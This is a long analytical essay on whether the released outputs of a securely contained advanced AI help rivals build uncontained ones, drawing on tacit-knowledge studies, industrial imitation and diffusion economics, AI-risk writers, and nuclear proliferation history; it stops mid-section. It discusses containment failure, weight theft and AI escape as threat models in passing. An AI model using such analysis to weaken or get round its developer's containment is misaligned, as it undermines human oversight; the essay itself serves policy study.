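# Whether the outputs of a contained advanced AI spread the ability to build uncontained ones

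## What the question asks and what a builder of advanced AI needs

A company that develops advanced artificial intelligence can profit from a system without giving anyone else a copy. It can keep the model's weights (the numbers, set during training, that determine what the model does) on its own guarded computers and sell or publish only the system's outputs, such as a chip layout, a faster algorithm, a mathematical proof, or an answer to a customer's question. This limits who can run the system, but it is less clear that it limits who can build another one, because the outputs may help. A rival that reads the algorithm or buys the chip may reach the same level of ability earlier, and may take none of the same precautions.

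A contained AI is a system whose weights, actions and access its developer securely controls, while some of its work reaches people outside the developer. An uncontained AI is a system of comparable ability that someone builds or runs without such controls. An output is anything the contained system produces that others can see, buy or use. The leader is the developer with the most capable system, and a follower is a developer trying to catch up. The lag is the time between the leader reaching a level of capability and a follower reaching it.

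If a spy copies the weights or the system escapes, containment has failed and there is little left to ask about outputs. The question is harder when containment works. A follower that catches up may control its own system just as strictly, so the ability to build uncontained AI can spread without any uncontained AI appearing. But as it spreads, more people could decide to do without the controls.

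### What a builder needs and what an output can supply

Building an advanced AI takes ideas, training compute, data, skilled people and some assurance that the goal is reachable. The ideas are the algorithms, network designs and training procedures. Training compute is the total amount of calculation used to train a model, which in practice requires large numbers of specialized chips and the electricity to run them. Data includes the text, images, code and worked solutions the model learns from. Skilled people are needed to get a large training run to work and to tell what has gone wrong when it doesn't. Assurance matters because everything else is expensive, and few backers will pay for an attempt that most experts think is hopeless.

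Some of these spread far more easily than others. An algorithm is a non-rival good, meaning that one laboratory's use of it doesn't limit another's, while a chip busy with one company's training run is unavailable to everyone else. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017) that if every developer had the same algorithms, or even the same source code, the remaining differences between them would come mainly from computation and data. Ideas can also make up for a shortage of chips. Researchers account for this with "effective compute", which is training compute adjusted for better methods. A method that halves the calculation needed for a given result doubles effective compute, so a follower that adopts it is about as well placed as if it had doubled its stock of chips.

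An output can meet these needs in four ways. First, it may contain a method. For example, the contained system finds a better training algorithm, the developer publishes it, and followers copy it. Economists call it a spillover when one party's research benefits others who did not pay for it. How much a follower gains from a spillover depends on its absorptive capacity, which is its ability to understand and use what it learns. That capacity depends on the follower doing research of its own. Bostrom lists building such capacity among the reasons firms do research even when they give the results away.

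An output may also serve as training data, as in distillation, where a follower trains its model on the answers of a leader's model. Or it may be a product that adds capacity. For example, a follower that buys a better chip gets more training compute without having to learn how the chip was designed. An output may also show that something can be done, and the help a follower gets from knowing this is called the demonstration effect. A follower that knows a rival has succeeded can invest in that line of work without worrying that the whole project is a mistake.

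One release often works in more than one of these ways. A published proof found by an AI, for example, gives others a technique and an example to train on, and shows that a machine can find such proofs. The developer's options for preventing each of these also vary. It can sell a chip without releasing the design files, or limit how many questions a customer may ask, but it can hardly sell a product while hiding that the product exists. Skilled people are the one need that no output supplies directly, although a system that answers a novice's questions at any hour may do part of their work.

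### Three meanings of "inevitably"

The claim that a contained AI's outputs inevitably spread the ability to build uncontained AI can mean that others will gain the ability eventually, that they will gain it sooner than they otherwise would have, or that they will gain it too soon for containment to serve its purpose. These meanings are easy to confuse, and evidence for one may be irrelevant to the others.

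Suppose the leader reaches a certain level of capability today. Let *U* be the number of months a follower would take to reach it without seeing the contained system's outputs, and let *A* be the number of months it would take with them. Let *N* be the number of months the leader must stay ahead for containment to be worthwhile. "Eventually" is true if *A* is finite, even if it is fifty years. "Sooner" is true if *U* − *A* is greater than zero, and the size of the difference measures how much the outputs help. "Too soon" is true if *A* is less than *N*.

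*N* might stand for the time needed to add a control mechanism, which in Bostrom's example takes six months to design, build and test once the rest of the AI is working. If, to use invented figures, *U* is 24 months and *A* is 15, the outputs bring the follower forward by nine months, but the leader still has the six it needs. If the leader needed 18 months, the outputs would make its plan fail, because the follower would arrive after 15 months instead of 24. If *U* were 12, an 18-month plan would fail even if the leader released nothing.

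So nobody can judge "sooner" without a figure for *U*, the baseline. *U* is hard to estimate because no one sees the same follower both with and without the outputs. A follower that studies a leader's algorithm and then succeeds may have been a month away from finding it. Unaided followers still read the open literature, run their own experiments and hire one another's staff, and Bostrom names the movement of staff and interns as an important channel for ideas. A fair comparison leaves all of that in place and removes only the contained system's outputs.

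A developer could reduce the help it gives followers to almost nothing by releasing nothing, but then no one outside could use the work of a very expensive system. Calling that help "inevitable" is meaningful only if the outputs worth releasing also help followers appreciably.

### Written knowledge and practical skill

How much a published method helps depends on how much of the necessary knowledge can be written down. Codified knowledge is written down in a form a stranger can use, such as a formula, a blueprint or computer code. Tacit knowledge, an idea that goes back to the physical chemist Michael Polanyi, is know-how that people hold through practice and have not written down. Kimble's *Knowledge management, codification and tacit knowledge* (2013) recounts Polanyi's example of a carpenter driving in a nail, who concentrates on the nail while a half-noticed awareness of the hammer guides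 the hand. Polanyi thought that people with this kind of skill would struggle to put into words what they were doing. He also held that a formula or a map means nothing to a reader who brings no tacit understanding to it, so even the most explicit document supplies only part of the knowledge the reader needs.

The sociologist Harry Collins (1974), in *The TEA Set*, traced how this worked in the spread of a new kind of gas laser. Physicists in the late 1960s wanted to run gas lasers at higher pressure to get more power, but the electric discharge then tended to collapse into an arc. A Canadian defense laboratory, which Collins calls Origin, avoided this by firing very short pulses across the axis of the beam. Its laser first ran early in 1968 and stayed classified for two years. The device was not large, the equipment cost between £500 and £2,000, and anyone who had already built the simplest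 version could build another in a few days.

In the summer of 1971, about eighteen months after Origin's announcement, Collins located seven British laboratories that had built such a laser or were trying to, and interviewed their members at length. Nobody Collins spoke to had succeeded from written sources alone, though several had tried and there was by then a considerable literature. The laboratories that got a laser working had visited or telephoned a laboratory that already had one, or had taken on people from it. Of the twelve transfers of know-how that Collins mapped, four involved someone moving for a long stay. Go-betweens were no use unless they had built the laser themselves, and respondents twice described failing to learn from someone who had all the particulars but had never built one.

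Some of this was reticence. A member of Origin told Collins that a published article is "always enough to show that you've done it" and never enough to let anyone else do it. But candor would not have solved the problem, because the builders themselves did not know which details mattered. Collins later gave the clearest example in Physics Today's *Q&A*. A newcomer with only a circuit diagram would naturally stand the big, heavy capacitor on the bench, which made the lead to the top electrode too long, and its inductance too high, for the laser to work. Someone who had been to another laboratory would have built a metal frame to hold the capacitor close to the electrode. People could also take too much care. One laboratory was given equations for the shape of the electrodes and the impression that the tolerances were small, and it found the machining impossible. Another British group filed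 the shapes roughly from templates, and an American one used lengths of aluminum banister rail, and both groups' electrodes worked perfectly well.

Print did spread the news that a high-pressure laser had worked. Most British scientists first heard of it from a short note in *New Scientist* in January 1970, months before the first formal article. The inventors had been told, in writing and in conversation, that the principle could not possibly work, so news of their success was useful even without details. This is close to a pure demonstration effect, because the note was only a few lines long and contained no usable instructions. However, Collins did not try to measure how many of the seven laboratories would have started without the news.

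The baseline for the laser is harder to establish. Early in 1970 no one else had run a gas laser above about half an atmosphere, which suggests that Origin had kept most of its lead through two years of secrecy. But Collins says in a footnote that a British government laboratory and a French one were at most six months behind Origin in building the more elaborate second design, and that the simpler first design seems not to have occurred to them. Collins does not reconcile the two remarks. If the footnote is right, outside help could have saved those two laboratories at most six months on the second design, but possibly much more on the first.

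One small laser is weak evidence for a general law, and Collins acknowledged that the case probably suited the argument unusually well. The field was new, so scientists had not learned the relevant skills in their training, and it was experimental, so the know-how was visible in the apparatus. In a later example with a longer delay, Collins (2001) reports in *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire* that Western scientists did not manage to repeat measurements on sapphire until 1999, about twenty years after Russian scientists made them. He attributes at least part of the delay to missing tacit knowledge.

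The economists Cowan, David and Foray (2000) took a more skeptical view of tacit knowledge in *The Explicit Economics of Knowledge Codification and Tacitness*. By Kimble's account, they divide knowledge into what people have already put into words, what no one could put into words (which they set aside as "not very interesting") and what people could put into words but have not. They argue that people often mistake this last kind for knowledge that cannot be written down. They also suspect that in many celebrated cases of tacit skill a manual exists, but everyone in the group knows it so well that a visitor never sees it opened. Whether people write down the rest depends on what they expect to gain and what it would cost. Someone has to work out the concepts and vocabulary, settle disagreements and keep the text up to date, which costs most when an activity is new and its terms are still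 changing.

That cost changes over time. Cowan and Foray (1997), in *The Economics of Codification and the Diffusion of Knowledge*, argued that recent technical changes were generally lowering it, and Steinmueller, in *Economics of knowledge codification*, likewise treats the boundary between tacit and codifiable knowledge as shifting when the means of codification improve. A footnote in Collins's 1974 paper gives some support for this. It describes a then recent article on the laser with scale drawings, instructions for making a special cutting tool, and manufacturers' part numbers. An American university laboratory was trying to build a laser from it. Its members began by telephoning the authors to check that the tolerances were correct, and the attempt was still under way when Collins wrote.

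Kimble doubts that knowledge can be fully codified. A manual has to explain its own terms or refer the reader to another manual, which has the same problem, and if Polanyi was right that tacit and explicit knowledge work only in combination, no one can work out the cost of each separately. A customer can put question after question to a contained AI that gives answers, which is closer to Collins's telephone calls than to a journal article, and the AI can write out every tolerance very cheaply. But Collins's go-betweens failed because they had never built the thing they were describing. It is an open question how far that would hold for an AI that had read everything but practiced only some of it.

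### Yudkowsky, Drexler and Bostrom on how others follow

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk who expects advanced AI to kill everyone unless its builders solve the problem of controlling it on their first serious try, gives the starkest estimate of the lag. In *AGI Ruin* (2022), he wrote that two years after the leading actor can destroy the world, five other actors will be able to as well. He argues that ever weaker actors, with an ever smaller share of the world's computing power, become able to build dangerous systems because GPUs, the chips on which developers train most models, are everywhere and researchers keep improving algorithms and publishing them. In his view, an agreement among all the powerful actors to refrain would only delay this, unless progress in hardware and software stopped across the whole Earth. He concludes that a leader gains little by keeping its own AI weak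 or confined to safe tasks, because that does not stop a less careful laboratory from building a dangerous one six months later. He thinks only a "pivotal act" would help, meaning a single very large action, carried out with an AI, that prevents everyone else from building a lethal one.

Neither of the two reasons depends on the outputs of a contained AI. Yudkowsky claims that even without those outputs, *U* is already shorter than any *N* worth having, and that outputs could only make a bad position worse. His figure varies from two years in one paragraph to six months, a year or three years in others, and he derives none of these from data. The claim depends largely on whether five other actors can really get the chips needed for the most capable systems, and on whether the leading laboratories keep publishing their algorithms.

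In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), the engineer K. Eric Drexler focuses more on what AI systems are for. His central concept is the AI service, which LessWrong's *AI Services (CAIS)* defines as a system that delivers bounded results for some task, using bounded resources in bounded time. Its opposite is an agent that pursues open-ended goals indefinitely. AI research consists of tasks, so services can come to perform it and then help develop further services, a point Drexler repeated in *Reframing Superintelligence + LLMs + 4 years*. He says that a complete range of services would include building dangerous agents, and writes that such agents lose their usefulness "even as their implementation becomes more accessible."

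The other half of Drexler's argument is that services make agents less useful. If services can already do whatever people would want an agent to do, there is less reason to build one, and anyone who does will release it into a world with very capable tools for analyzing and monitoring agents. In symbols, outputs lower *A*, but defensive outputs may lower *N* as well. This is more reassuring about typical developers than exceptional ones. Drexler grants that services could empower bad actors, and that people who build agents with open-ended goals, such as making as much money as possible, present particularly difficult problems. He also writes about AI services in general rather than one developer's guarded system, so his argument applies only as far as outsiders can use a contained AI for AI research.

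Bostrom writes about openness, by which he mostly means publishing source code, algorithms and scientific insights freely and promptly. He treats openness as having several dimensions, each a matter of degree, and a developer with a contained AI is only partly open, since it guards the weights but releases some of the results. His main worry is a close race. When everyone has the same methods, more developers get near the front, and a leader may lose its place to someone less careful if it stops for six months to work on control or adopts a safety measure that makes its system much slower. A larger pool of developers near the front is also more likely to contain at least one team willing to go ahead without adequate safeguards. If each follower had a one-in-ten chance of doing so, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of five would is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41 percent. With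 twenty followers it is about 88 percent.

Bostrom calls the analysis tentative and gives several reasons for caution about this conclusion. Copying an idea takes time and effort, so its originator may keep an effective monopoly for a while even after explaining it publicly. Letting outsiders examine an advanced system may increase its safety more than its power. Openness about what a system can do, as distinct from how it works, lets governments and the public prepare, although it may also quicken the race. Bostrom also suggests that if the dangerous stage is still a fair way off, whatever a developer reveals now may well have spread widely by then anyway.

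## How fast industrial knowledge has leaked and new technologies have spread

Bostrom remarks that copying an idea takes time and effort, and economists have tried to measure how much. They have asked companies how soon rivals learned of their work, what it cost those rivals to copy it, and how long a new technique took to spread through an industry or from one country to another. Most of the answers concern chemicals, drugs, machinery and electronics, and none concerns anything like a contained AI. But they show roughly how well ordinary commercial secrecy works, and how much a follower still has to do after learning the secret.

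### When rivals find out

The economist Edwin Mansfield published the standard figures in 1985, from a survey of 100 American firms. On average, rivals learned of a firm's decision to develop a new product or process within about 12 to 18 months. They knew in detail how the product or process worked within about a year of its development. At that rate, competitors would know about a four-year project before it was half finished.

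*Information Leakage, Imitation, and the Patent System* (Czarnitzki and Van Criekingen, 2021) used a 2014 survey of firms in Flanders, the northern part of Belgium, with questions close to Mansfield's. Of 423 firms that did research, 65 percent said that important decisions about it had leaked to competitors. Only 82 firms said how long the leak took, and their average was 14.9 months. About 46 percent of the sample said that someone had imitated their products or processes in the past ten years, on average 19 months after launch. The average leakage time is in the middle of Mansfield's range from three decades earlier, so there is no sign here that the internet sped up leaks.

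That comparison is shaky, because Mansfield surveyed large American research spenders and the Flemish firms had 46 employees on average. In trial interviews, the Flemish firms also struggled to answer the question about timing, even roughly. Firms can also report only the leaks they have noticed. The evidence linking leaks to copying is stronger. After allowing for size, age, industry and research spending, Czarnitzki and Van Criekingen found that firms whose decisions had leaked were about 17 percentage points more likely to report imitation. Firms that did more basic research, as opposed to applied research and development, reported less imitation.

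Some know-how leaks through ordinary professional conversation. Von Hippel (1988) observed in *The Sources of Innovation* that engineers often cannot find the know-how they need in print, and that the people most likely to have it work for competitors that make similar products. Collins's laser builders were in much the same position when they telephoned one another.

Companies still rely heavily on secrecy. *Protecting Their Intellectual Assets* (Cohen, Nelson and Walsh, 2000) surveyed 3,240 American industrial laboratories in 1994 and analyzed 1,165 of the 1,478 replies, leaving out the smallest businesses. Managers reported the share of their recent innovations for which each method of protection had worked. For new products, secrecy and lead time (getting to market first) were the most effective, each working for just over half of innovations, and patents were the least effective of the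 main methods. For new manufacturing processes, secrecy was clearly the most effective, which is not surprising, since customers seldom see the factory.

This was a large change from the 1983 survey by Levin, Klevorick and colleagues (1987). Among the 33 industries that appear in both surveys, secrecy ranked as one of the two best ways to protect a product in none in 1983 and in 24 by 1994. Cohen and colleagues could not explain the change, though many firms told them that a patent gives away too much. One chemical executive asked, "Will a patent teach our competitors and give the shop away?" Japanese firms that answered the same questions at about the same time rated secrecy the least effective of the major methods, so the American pattern may not be general.

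"Effective" here means that the method protected the firm's competitive advantage. A firm can keep that advantage for years even if its rivals understand what it has done. Still, the difference between products and processes is relevant to a developer with a contained AI, who releases the AI's outputs but keeps its training methods secret.

### What it costs to copy

A firm can know how a rival's product works without yet being able to make one. In *Microeconomics of Technological Innovation*, Mansfield describes a study he published with Mark Schwartz and Samuel Wagner in 1981, the first to measure this gap. It covered 48 new products from major chemical, drug, electronics and machinery firms in the northeastern United States. Rivals had already copied 34 of the products. For the other 14, the innovating firms estimated what it would take to copy them legally.

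Imitation cost in this study covers everything the imitator spends up to launch, including applied research, a prototype or pilot plant, the factory and its equipment, and the start of manufacturing and marketing. If the product is patented, it also includes the cost of inventing around the patent. Imitation time runs from the start of the imitator's research to the day it begins selling the product.

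On average, copying cost about 65 percent as much as the original and took about 70 percent as long. For about half of the products, copying cost either less than 40 percent or more than 90 percent as much as the original, and for about half it took either less than 40 percent as long or longer than the original. For roughly one product in seven, copying cost at least as much as inventing had. In many of those cases, the innovator had an edge from long experience with related products, and its patents did not disclose that experience.

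Patents often did little to hold imitators back. Rivals copied 60 percent of the successful patented products within four years. The firms estimated that a patent raised the cost of imitation by a median of 11 percent. The figure was about 30 percent for prescription drugs, whose composition a competitor could otherwise work out cheaply, and about 7 percent for electronics and machinery. The firms thought that patents had delayed the first imitator by less than a few months for about half of the innovations, but by four years or more for about 15 percent.

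Suppose an innovation cost the leader 100 units of money and took four years. At the average ratios, a follower spends 65 units and takes 2.8 years, which is 35 units and a little over 14 months less than the leader. Those 14 months equal *U* − *A*, the time saved by seeing the leader's product, only if the follower would also have needed four years unaided. A weaker follower might have needed eight years, and one already working on the same idea might have needed one.

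The ratios also leave out the date on which the follower starts. For an innovation that took the leader four years, the gap between the two launches depends on both:

| When the follower starts | Its time relative to the leader's | How long after the leader it launches |
|---|---|---|
| At the leader's launch | 0.40 | 1.6 years |
| At the leader's launch | 0.70 | 2.8 years |
| At the leader's launch | 1.00 | 4 years |
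| One year after launch, when it learns how the product works | 0.70 | 3.8 years |
| 12 to 18 months into the leader's project, on news of the decision | 1.00 | 1 to 1.5 years |

The last row assumes that the leader made its decision at the outset and that the follower learned only of that decision. The follower saves no work and pays the full 100 units, but it still arrives well before one that waits for the launch and then copies at the average speed. So news that a leader is seriously trying can be worth more than the details of how it succeeded, provided the follower is willing and able to pay for a four-year project based on a rumor.

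### Why followers need research of their own

In 1989, Wesley Cohen and Daniel Levinthal gave the usual explanation of why imitation is rarely free. They argued that a firm's research produces inventions and also builds absorptive capacity, the ability to make use of outside knowledge. People who have worked on a problem are better able to recognize a useful result, judge whether it is right and adapt it to their own purposes. Leaks may even encourage research, since a firm whose rivals publish useful results has more reason to keep staff who can understand them.

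Mansfield took much the same view, and called research a "window" on what others are doing. Firms that spend heavily on research tend to adopt other people's technology quickly. Countries that spend heavily on research in an industry also tend to start producing its new products sooner, even when someone else invented them. These correlations could partly reflect good management, which might lead a firm both to do research and to adopt new things early. There is better evidence that using outside knowledge is a skill in itself. In *Industrial Innovation in Japan and the United States*, Mansfield found that Japanese firms tended to develop and launch products faster and more cheaply than American ones, but apparently only when the innovation drew on technology from outside the firm.

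If absorptive capacity matters this much, a leader's published results should mostly help the laboratories just behind it, which have the staff and the half-finished experiments to use them. A newcomer might gain very little from the same paper. Publication would then shrink the leader's advantage without greatly increasing the number of developers at the front. Bostrom worried about both a smaller lead and a larger number of developers, and these problems call for different remedies.

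### Where the knowledge goes

Knowledge seems to spread more easily over short distances. Jaffe, Trajtenberg and Henderson (1993) studied this using patents, which cite the earlier patents they build on. Inventors in one field often cluster in one place, so a local citation is weak evidence that proximity helped. They therefore paired each citing patent with a control patent of similar date and technology that did not cite the original. The citing patents came from the original's home area more often than the controls did, especially within metropolitan areas, so proximity itself probably helped. This difference faded only very slowly with time.

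Peter Thompson and Melanie Fox-Kean later objected that broad technology classes made for poor controls. When they used much finer classes, the effect within the United States disappeared. Kwon, Lee and colleagues (2019) repeated the test in *Knowledge spillovers and patent citations* on far larger samples, starting from patents that the United States granted in 1976, 1986, 1996 and 2006. With the finest controls, they also found no effect for the 1976 patents, but they did find one for each later year, and it grew over time. For the 2006 patents, about 18 percent of citing patents came from the same state as the original, compared with about 13 percent of the controls. For countries, the figures were 78 and 58 percent. California accounted for much of the rise, though the trend held without it.

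Citations are an imperfect measure of learning, because lawyers and patent examiners add some of them. They also appear some time after the learning itself. Adams, Clemmons and Stephan, in *How Rapidly Does Science Leak Out?*, measured the usual age of cited work and found a typical lag of 3.3 years for science passing between firms and 4.8 years for technology. This need not conflict with Mansfield's figure of about a year, because his firms reported when rivals knew how something worked, while a citation appears only after someone has used the knowledge in new work and written it up.

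People also carry knowledge when they change jobs, and there is now some evidence of this for AI. Wang, Feng and Sun (2025), in *AI Spillover is Different*, searched about 460 million American job records from 2010 to 2023 for AI-related words, identified some 1.2 million AI workers, and tracked their moves into 2,189 public companies. Companies that hired from firms with a larger share of AI workers had higher sales, given their own labor, capital and materials. Wang and colleagues estimate the contribution to productivity at around 0.5 percent. Earlier studies had found 2 to 3 percent for information technology staff in general, but AI workers were only about a tenth as numerous, so they conclude that the effect relative to the number of workers is two to three times larger for AI.

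They also found that the gain came mainly from hiring out of "flat" firms, which have few layers of management, or "lean" firms, which have many staff who build prototypes and run experiments. However, flatness was measured by dividing a firm's number of employees by its number of management levels, which cannot exceed twelve. A very large employer therefore looks flat almost automatically, and the result may be partly about size. Selling more because of AI staff is also far short of being able to build an advanced AI, which most of these companies were presumably not trying to do. Hiring of this kind is also part of the baseline *U*.

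### What others gain overall

A broader measure compares the return a firm earns on its research with the return to society. For 17 industrial innovations, most of them fairly routine, Mansfield and co-workers estimated a median return of 25 percent to the innovator and 56 percent to society. But much of the return to society, as they calculated it, is the benefit to customers who pay less or buy more, which brings them no closer to being able to make the product themselves.

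It is difficult to measure how much firms learn from each other's research, because one firm's research can help others that work on similar technology and hurt those that sell similar products. *Identifying Technology Spillovers and Product Market Rivalry* (Bloom, Schankerman and Van Reenen, 2013) separated these two effects in data on American firms. It used changes in federal and state tax incentives, which lead some firms to do more research for reasons unrelated to their prospects. The help to other firms outweighed the harm by so much that the social return to research was at least twice the private return. *Have R&D Spillovers Changed?* (Lucking, Bloom and Van Reenen) extended the data to 2015 and found no sign that the gap between the two returns was narrowing. If anything, the ratio of social to private returns had risen from about three to about four.

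Bloom and colleagues also found that smaller firms' research helped other firms less, because smaller firms tend to work in technological niches. That fits the idea of absorptive capacity, since few other firms are equipped to use research from a niche. The leading AI developers, by contrast, work on much the same kind of system as their followers, so their research should spill over more than most.

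### Using a technology and being able to make it

A new technique can take a long time to come into general use, even after everyone knows about it. Mansfield found that in coal, steel, railroads and brewing, it generally took more than ten years after the first commercial use of an important new method, such as the continuous mining machine, for all the major American firms to begin using it. Large firms moved sooner than small ones, and profitable methods spread faster. Within multinational companies, transfers became much faster over time. About 27 percent of the technologies that American parents passed to subsidiaries in developed countries from 1960 to 1968 were less than five years old, compared with about 75 percent from 1969 to 1978.

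Delays between countries have been much longer. In *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (2010), Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn used two centuries of data on 15 technologies in 166 countries to estimate adoption lags, the time between a technology's invention and its arrival in a given country. The average lag was 45 years, and newer technologies arrived sooner than older ones had. In *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?* (2018), Comin and Martí Mestieri separated when a technology arrives from how intensively a country goes on to use it. They found that the gap between rich and poor countries had narrowed for arrival times but widened for intensity of use. Mansfield had reported that countries that start late tend to replace their old methods faster once they start. The two findings are compatible if late starters move quickly for a while and then level off at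 a lower rate of use.

All of these studies count users. Steam power, electricity and computers are general-purpose technologies, meaning that most of the economy comes to use them, they keep improving and they prompt further inventions. The use of each spread much further than the ability to build the equipment. Germany's first steam railway opened in 1835 between Nuremberg and Fürth, with a locomotive from Robert Stephenson's works in Newcastle and an English driver. A factory could replace its steam engine with electric motors powered from the grid without anyone there knowing how to build a turbine. Almost every country uses computers today, but only a few companies can make the most advanced processors.

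By the same reasoning, millions of people might use a contained AI every day while almost all of them remain as unable to build one as they were before. But using a general-purpose technology can also help people learn to make it. Railways carried the coal and iron that locomotive works needed, electric motors drove the machine tools that shaped generators, and engineers design new computers on old ones. This may be especially true of AI if, as Drexler argued, AI research is a set of tasks that AI services can perform. Customers who use a contained AI to write and debug training code may learn more about building another than those who use it for accounting, who learn next to nothing about it, and a count of users doesn't distinguish between the two groups.

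### How far the figures apply to AI

The imitation ratios are a poor guide to how much a contained AI's outputs would help a follower build its own AI. Mansfield's imitators wanted to make the product they were looking at, and could buy one and take it apart. A follower can also take apart a chip designed by a contained AI, but it wants the AI, which is still on the leader's computers. A closer parallel is a secret manufacturing process that outsiders know only through the goods it makes. Cohen and colleagues found that secrecy protected processes about as often as it protected products, and that no other method protected processes nearly as often. So for most outputs, 30 percent is probably too high an estimate of the time a follower would save, but it may be too low for an output that is itself a better way of training AI, because copying code costs far less than copying a chemical plant.

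The imitation costs in Mansfield's 1981 study included the cost of the plant. The nearest equivalent in AI is training compute, and a follower that knows the leader's method still needs the chips. The imitators in the study were also mostly firms that could afford to compete. If a training run costs $1 billion, a follower that saves 35 percent still has to find $650 million, and one that can't raise the money can't imitate the leader at all, whatever the average ratio of imitation cost to innovation cost.

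The data are also old. The ratios come from products launched around the 1970s, and nobody appears to have repeated the study on a similar scale for software or AI. Some of the answers were innovators' guesses about what copying would cost someone else, and a firm proud of its work could easily have guessed too high. All 48 products had reached the market, so the sample leaves out any that a firm shelved because it expected rivals to copy them too cheaply.

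In the 1980s and 1990s, an imitator had to pay its own engineers to read the patents, run the experiments and find out why the first prototype failed, and that work was much of the reason copying cost 65 percent as much as the original innovation. A follower today can give part of that work to an AI system, possibly one it rents from the leader. The leader might therefore make its followers' research cheaper even if it reveals nothing about how it built the system. Surveys from the 1980s and 1990s could not have measured this effect.

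## Nuclear weapons: published physics, scarce material and practical skill

Governments that wanted an atomic bomb after August 1945 could not buy one and take it apart, as the companies in Mansfield's study could usually do with a rival's product. The United States guarded the weapons, blueprints and factories, but it had shown everyone that the bomb worked, and within a week of Hiroshima it published an official account of the project. Other states then built their own bombs, some with stolen documents or foreign advisers and some with very little help.

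The most expensive ingredient was fissile material, meaning uranium or plutonium that can sustain an explosive chain reaction. Uranium straight from a mine is unsuitable, and producing either material takes large industrial plants. Most of the dates below come from MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines* (1996), and the starting dates of secret programs are approximate.

| State | Program began | First test | Outside help with the design | Source of the material |
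|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1942 | 1945 | British and refugee scientists | Its own plants |
| Soviet Union | 1945 | 1949 | A spy's description of the American bomb | Its own plants, with some uranium from occupied Germany |
| Britain | 1947 | 1952 | Scientists who had worked on the American bomb | Mostly its own reactors |
| France | 1955 | 1960 | None known | Its own reactors |
| China | About 1955 | 1964 | Papers that Soviet advisers left behind | A plant that drew on Soviet plans |
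| India | About 1964 | 1974 | Unclear | A reactor from Canada |
| Pakistan | About 1974 | 1998 | Reportedly a Chinese design | A plant that drew on Dutch plans |
| North Korea | Unclear | 2006 | Unclear | Its own reactor |

Israel has never admitted to having nuclear weapons. South Africa had one by 1979, eight years after it started its weapons program, and later dismantled its arsenal. Pakistan could probably have tested a weapon long before it did in 1998.

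On average, the imitators Mansfield studied took 70 percent as long as the original inventors. These states all took longer than the Americans' three years: the Soviet Union took four, Britain five and China nine. They may still have gained a lot from the United States, because none of them had its money and industry, and without help they might have needed far longer. MacKenzie, a sociologist who wrote the chapter on the bomb with Graham Spinardi, also warns against using these dates to measure how hard a bomb is to design, because each program had to produce the material as well.

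### What the Smyth Report gave away

Before the atomic bombings of Japan, General Leslie Groves, who ran the American bomb project, had the Princeton physicist Henry DeWolf Smyth write its history. The government released it on August 12, 1945. The historian Alex Wellerstein, in *Los Alamos and the Smyth Report* (2012), describes it as a delicate balance between openness and secrecy. Smyth explained nuclear fission and its military importance, outlined how to produce fissile material, and described the general principle of one type of bomb, but left out the type used on Nagasaki. He wrote in the preface to the report, *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes* (1945), that secrecy had affected both its content and its emphasis.

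Smyth's book emphasized physics, much of which had been in the journals before the war. Princeton Alumni Weekly's *How the First Historian of the A-Bomb Achieved a Misinformation Coup* calls it "brilliantly misleading" because the harder problems were in chemistry, engineering and metallurgy, which Smyth mostly passed over. The release still alarmed the British government, and outsiders soon began working out details it had left out. In the fall of 1945, nine physicists at the University of Pennsylvania set out to learn how the bomb worked and publish the details, according to Physics Today's *A tale of openness and secrecy*, but the War Department did not share their view of scientific secrecy. In 1946 a high-school physics teacher in the Midwest reportedly used the book to calculate the size of an atomic bomb.

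The most useful thing in the book was probably the news that the Americans had produced both plutonium and the right kind of uranium. During the war they had not known which route would work, so they paid for several at once. A later project that knew both had worked could pick one and save the cost of the other. MacKenzie and Spinardi think this considerably helped the early Soviet project, which concentrated on plutonium. The news took only a few sentences and had almost no technical content, but it may have saved a later project more than pages of physics that it could have found in a library.

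### A spy's description and the Soviet bomb

Klaus Fuchs was a German refugee physicist in the British team at Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that designed the bomb. In June 1945 he drove to Santa Fe and gave a courier a description and diagram of the weapon his colleagues were about to test. This was theft, so it is a case of containment failing. A follower would probably gain more from such a theft than from anything the leader chose to release.

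Yuli Khariton, who led the Soviet design work, received the documents with a few trusted colleagues later that year. They had begun their own design but decided it would be safer to copy one that worked. Even with Stalin's backing, the copy took four years. Khariton later said the information had not substantially reduced the experimental work, because his staff had to repeat all the same calculations and experiments. When he requested 70 people for the new design center, officials asked why he needed so many, but he eventually needed many times that number. Khariton had a reason to play down what his team owed to spies, but the time and staff needed to make the copy support his account.

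Historians commonly estimate that espionage saved the Soviet Union one to two years. David Holloway, in *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994), judged that the country could have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without intelligence about the American one, which implies a slightly larger saving. His estimate is plausible because the second Soviet test, in 1951, used a Soviet design. Material may have held the project back more than design did. Igor Kurchatov, its scientific director, reportedly said that the hundred or so tons of uranium compounds that Soviet teams found in Germany in 1945 had saved about a year. If so, the uranium saved roughly as much time as the espionage did.

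The demonstration effect may have been larger than either. The Soviet Union had been receiving intelligence about the bomb since 1941, yet it kept its own research small throughout the war. Its crash program began in August 1945, two weeks after Hiroshima. Intelligence alone had not convinced Stalin's government that a bomb was worth the enormous expense. Later tests also encouraged other governments. Many in France had thought that only a superpower could build a bomb, and Britain's success in 1952 weakened that belief. China's test in 1964 had a similar effect in developing countries.

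The hydrogen bomb, a far more powerful weapon set off by an atomic bomb, gives a rough check on this. The United States took seven years from its first atomic test to its first hydrogen test, partly because its scientists seriously doubted that their early designs could work. The Soviet Union took four years, Britain five and China three, all knowing that another country had already done it. Only France, at eight years, was slower than the United States. Another reason for the faster progress, MacKenzie and Spinardi suggest, is that this second step may depend less on unwritten skill than the first.

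### Physicists without secrets: the Nth Country Experiment

By the 1960s American officials wanted to know how much protection secrecy still gave. Livermore, the second American weapons laboratory, hired physicists who had just finished their doctorates and asked them to design a bomb from public sources. The declassified papers, quoted in Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb*, give the aim as "to see if a few capable physicists, unfamiliar with nuclear weapons," could produce a credible design. The project was called the Nth Country Experiment, after the question of which country would be the next, or "Nth," to get the bomb.

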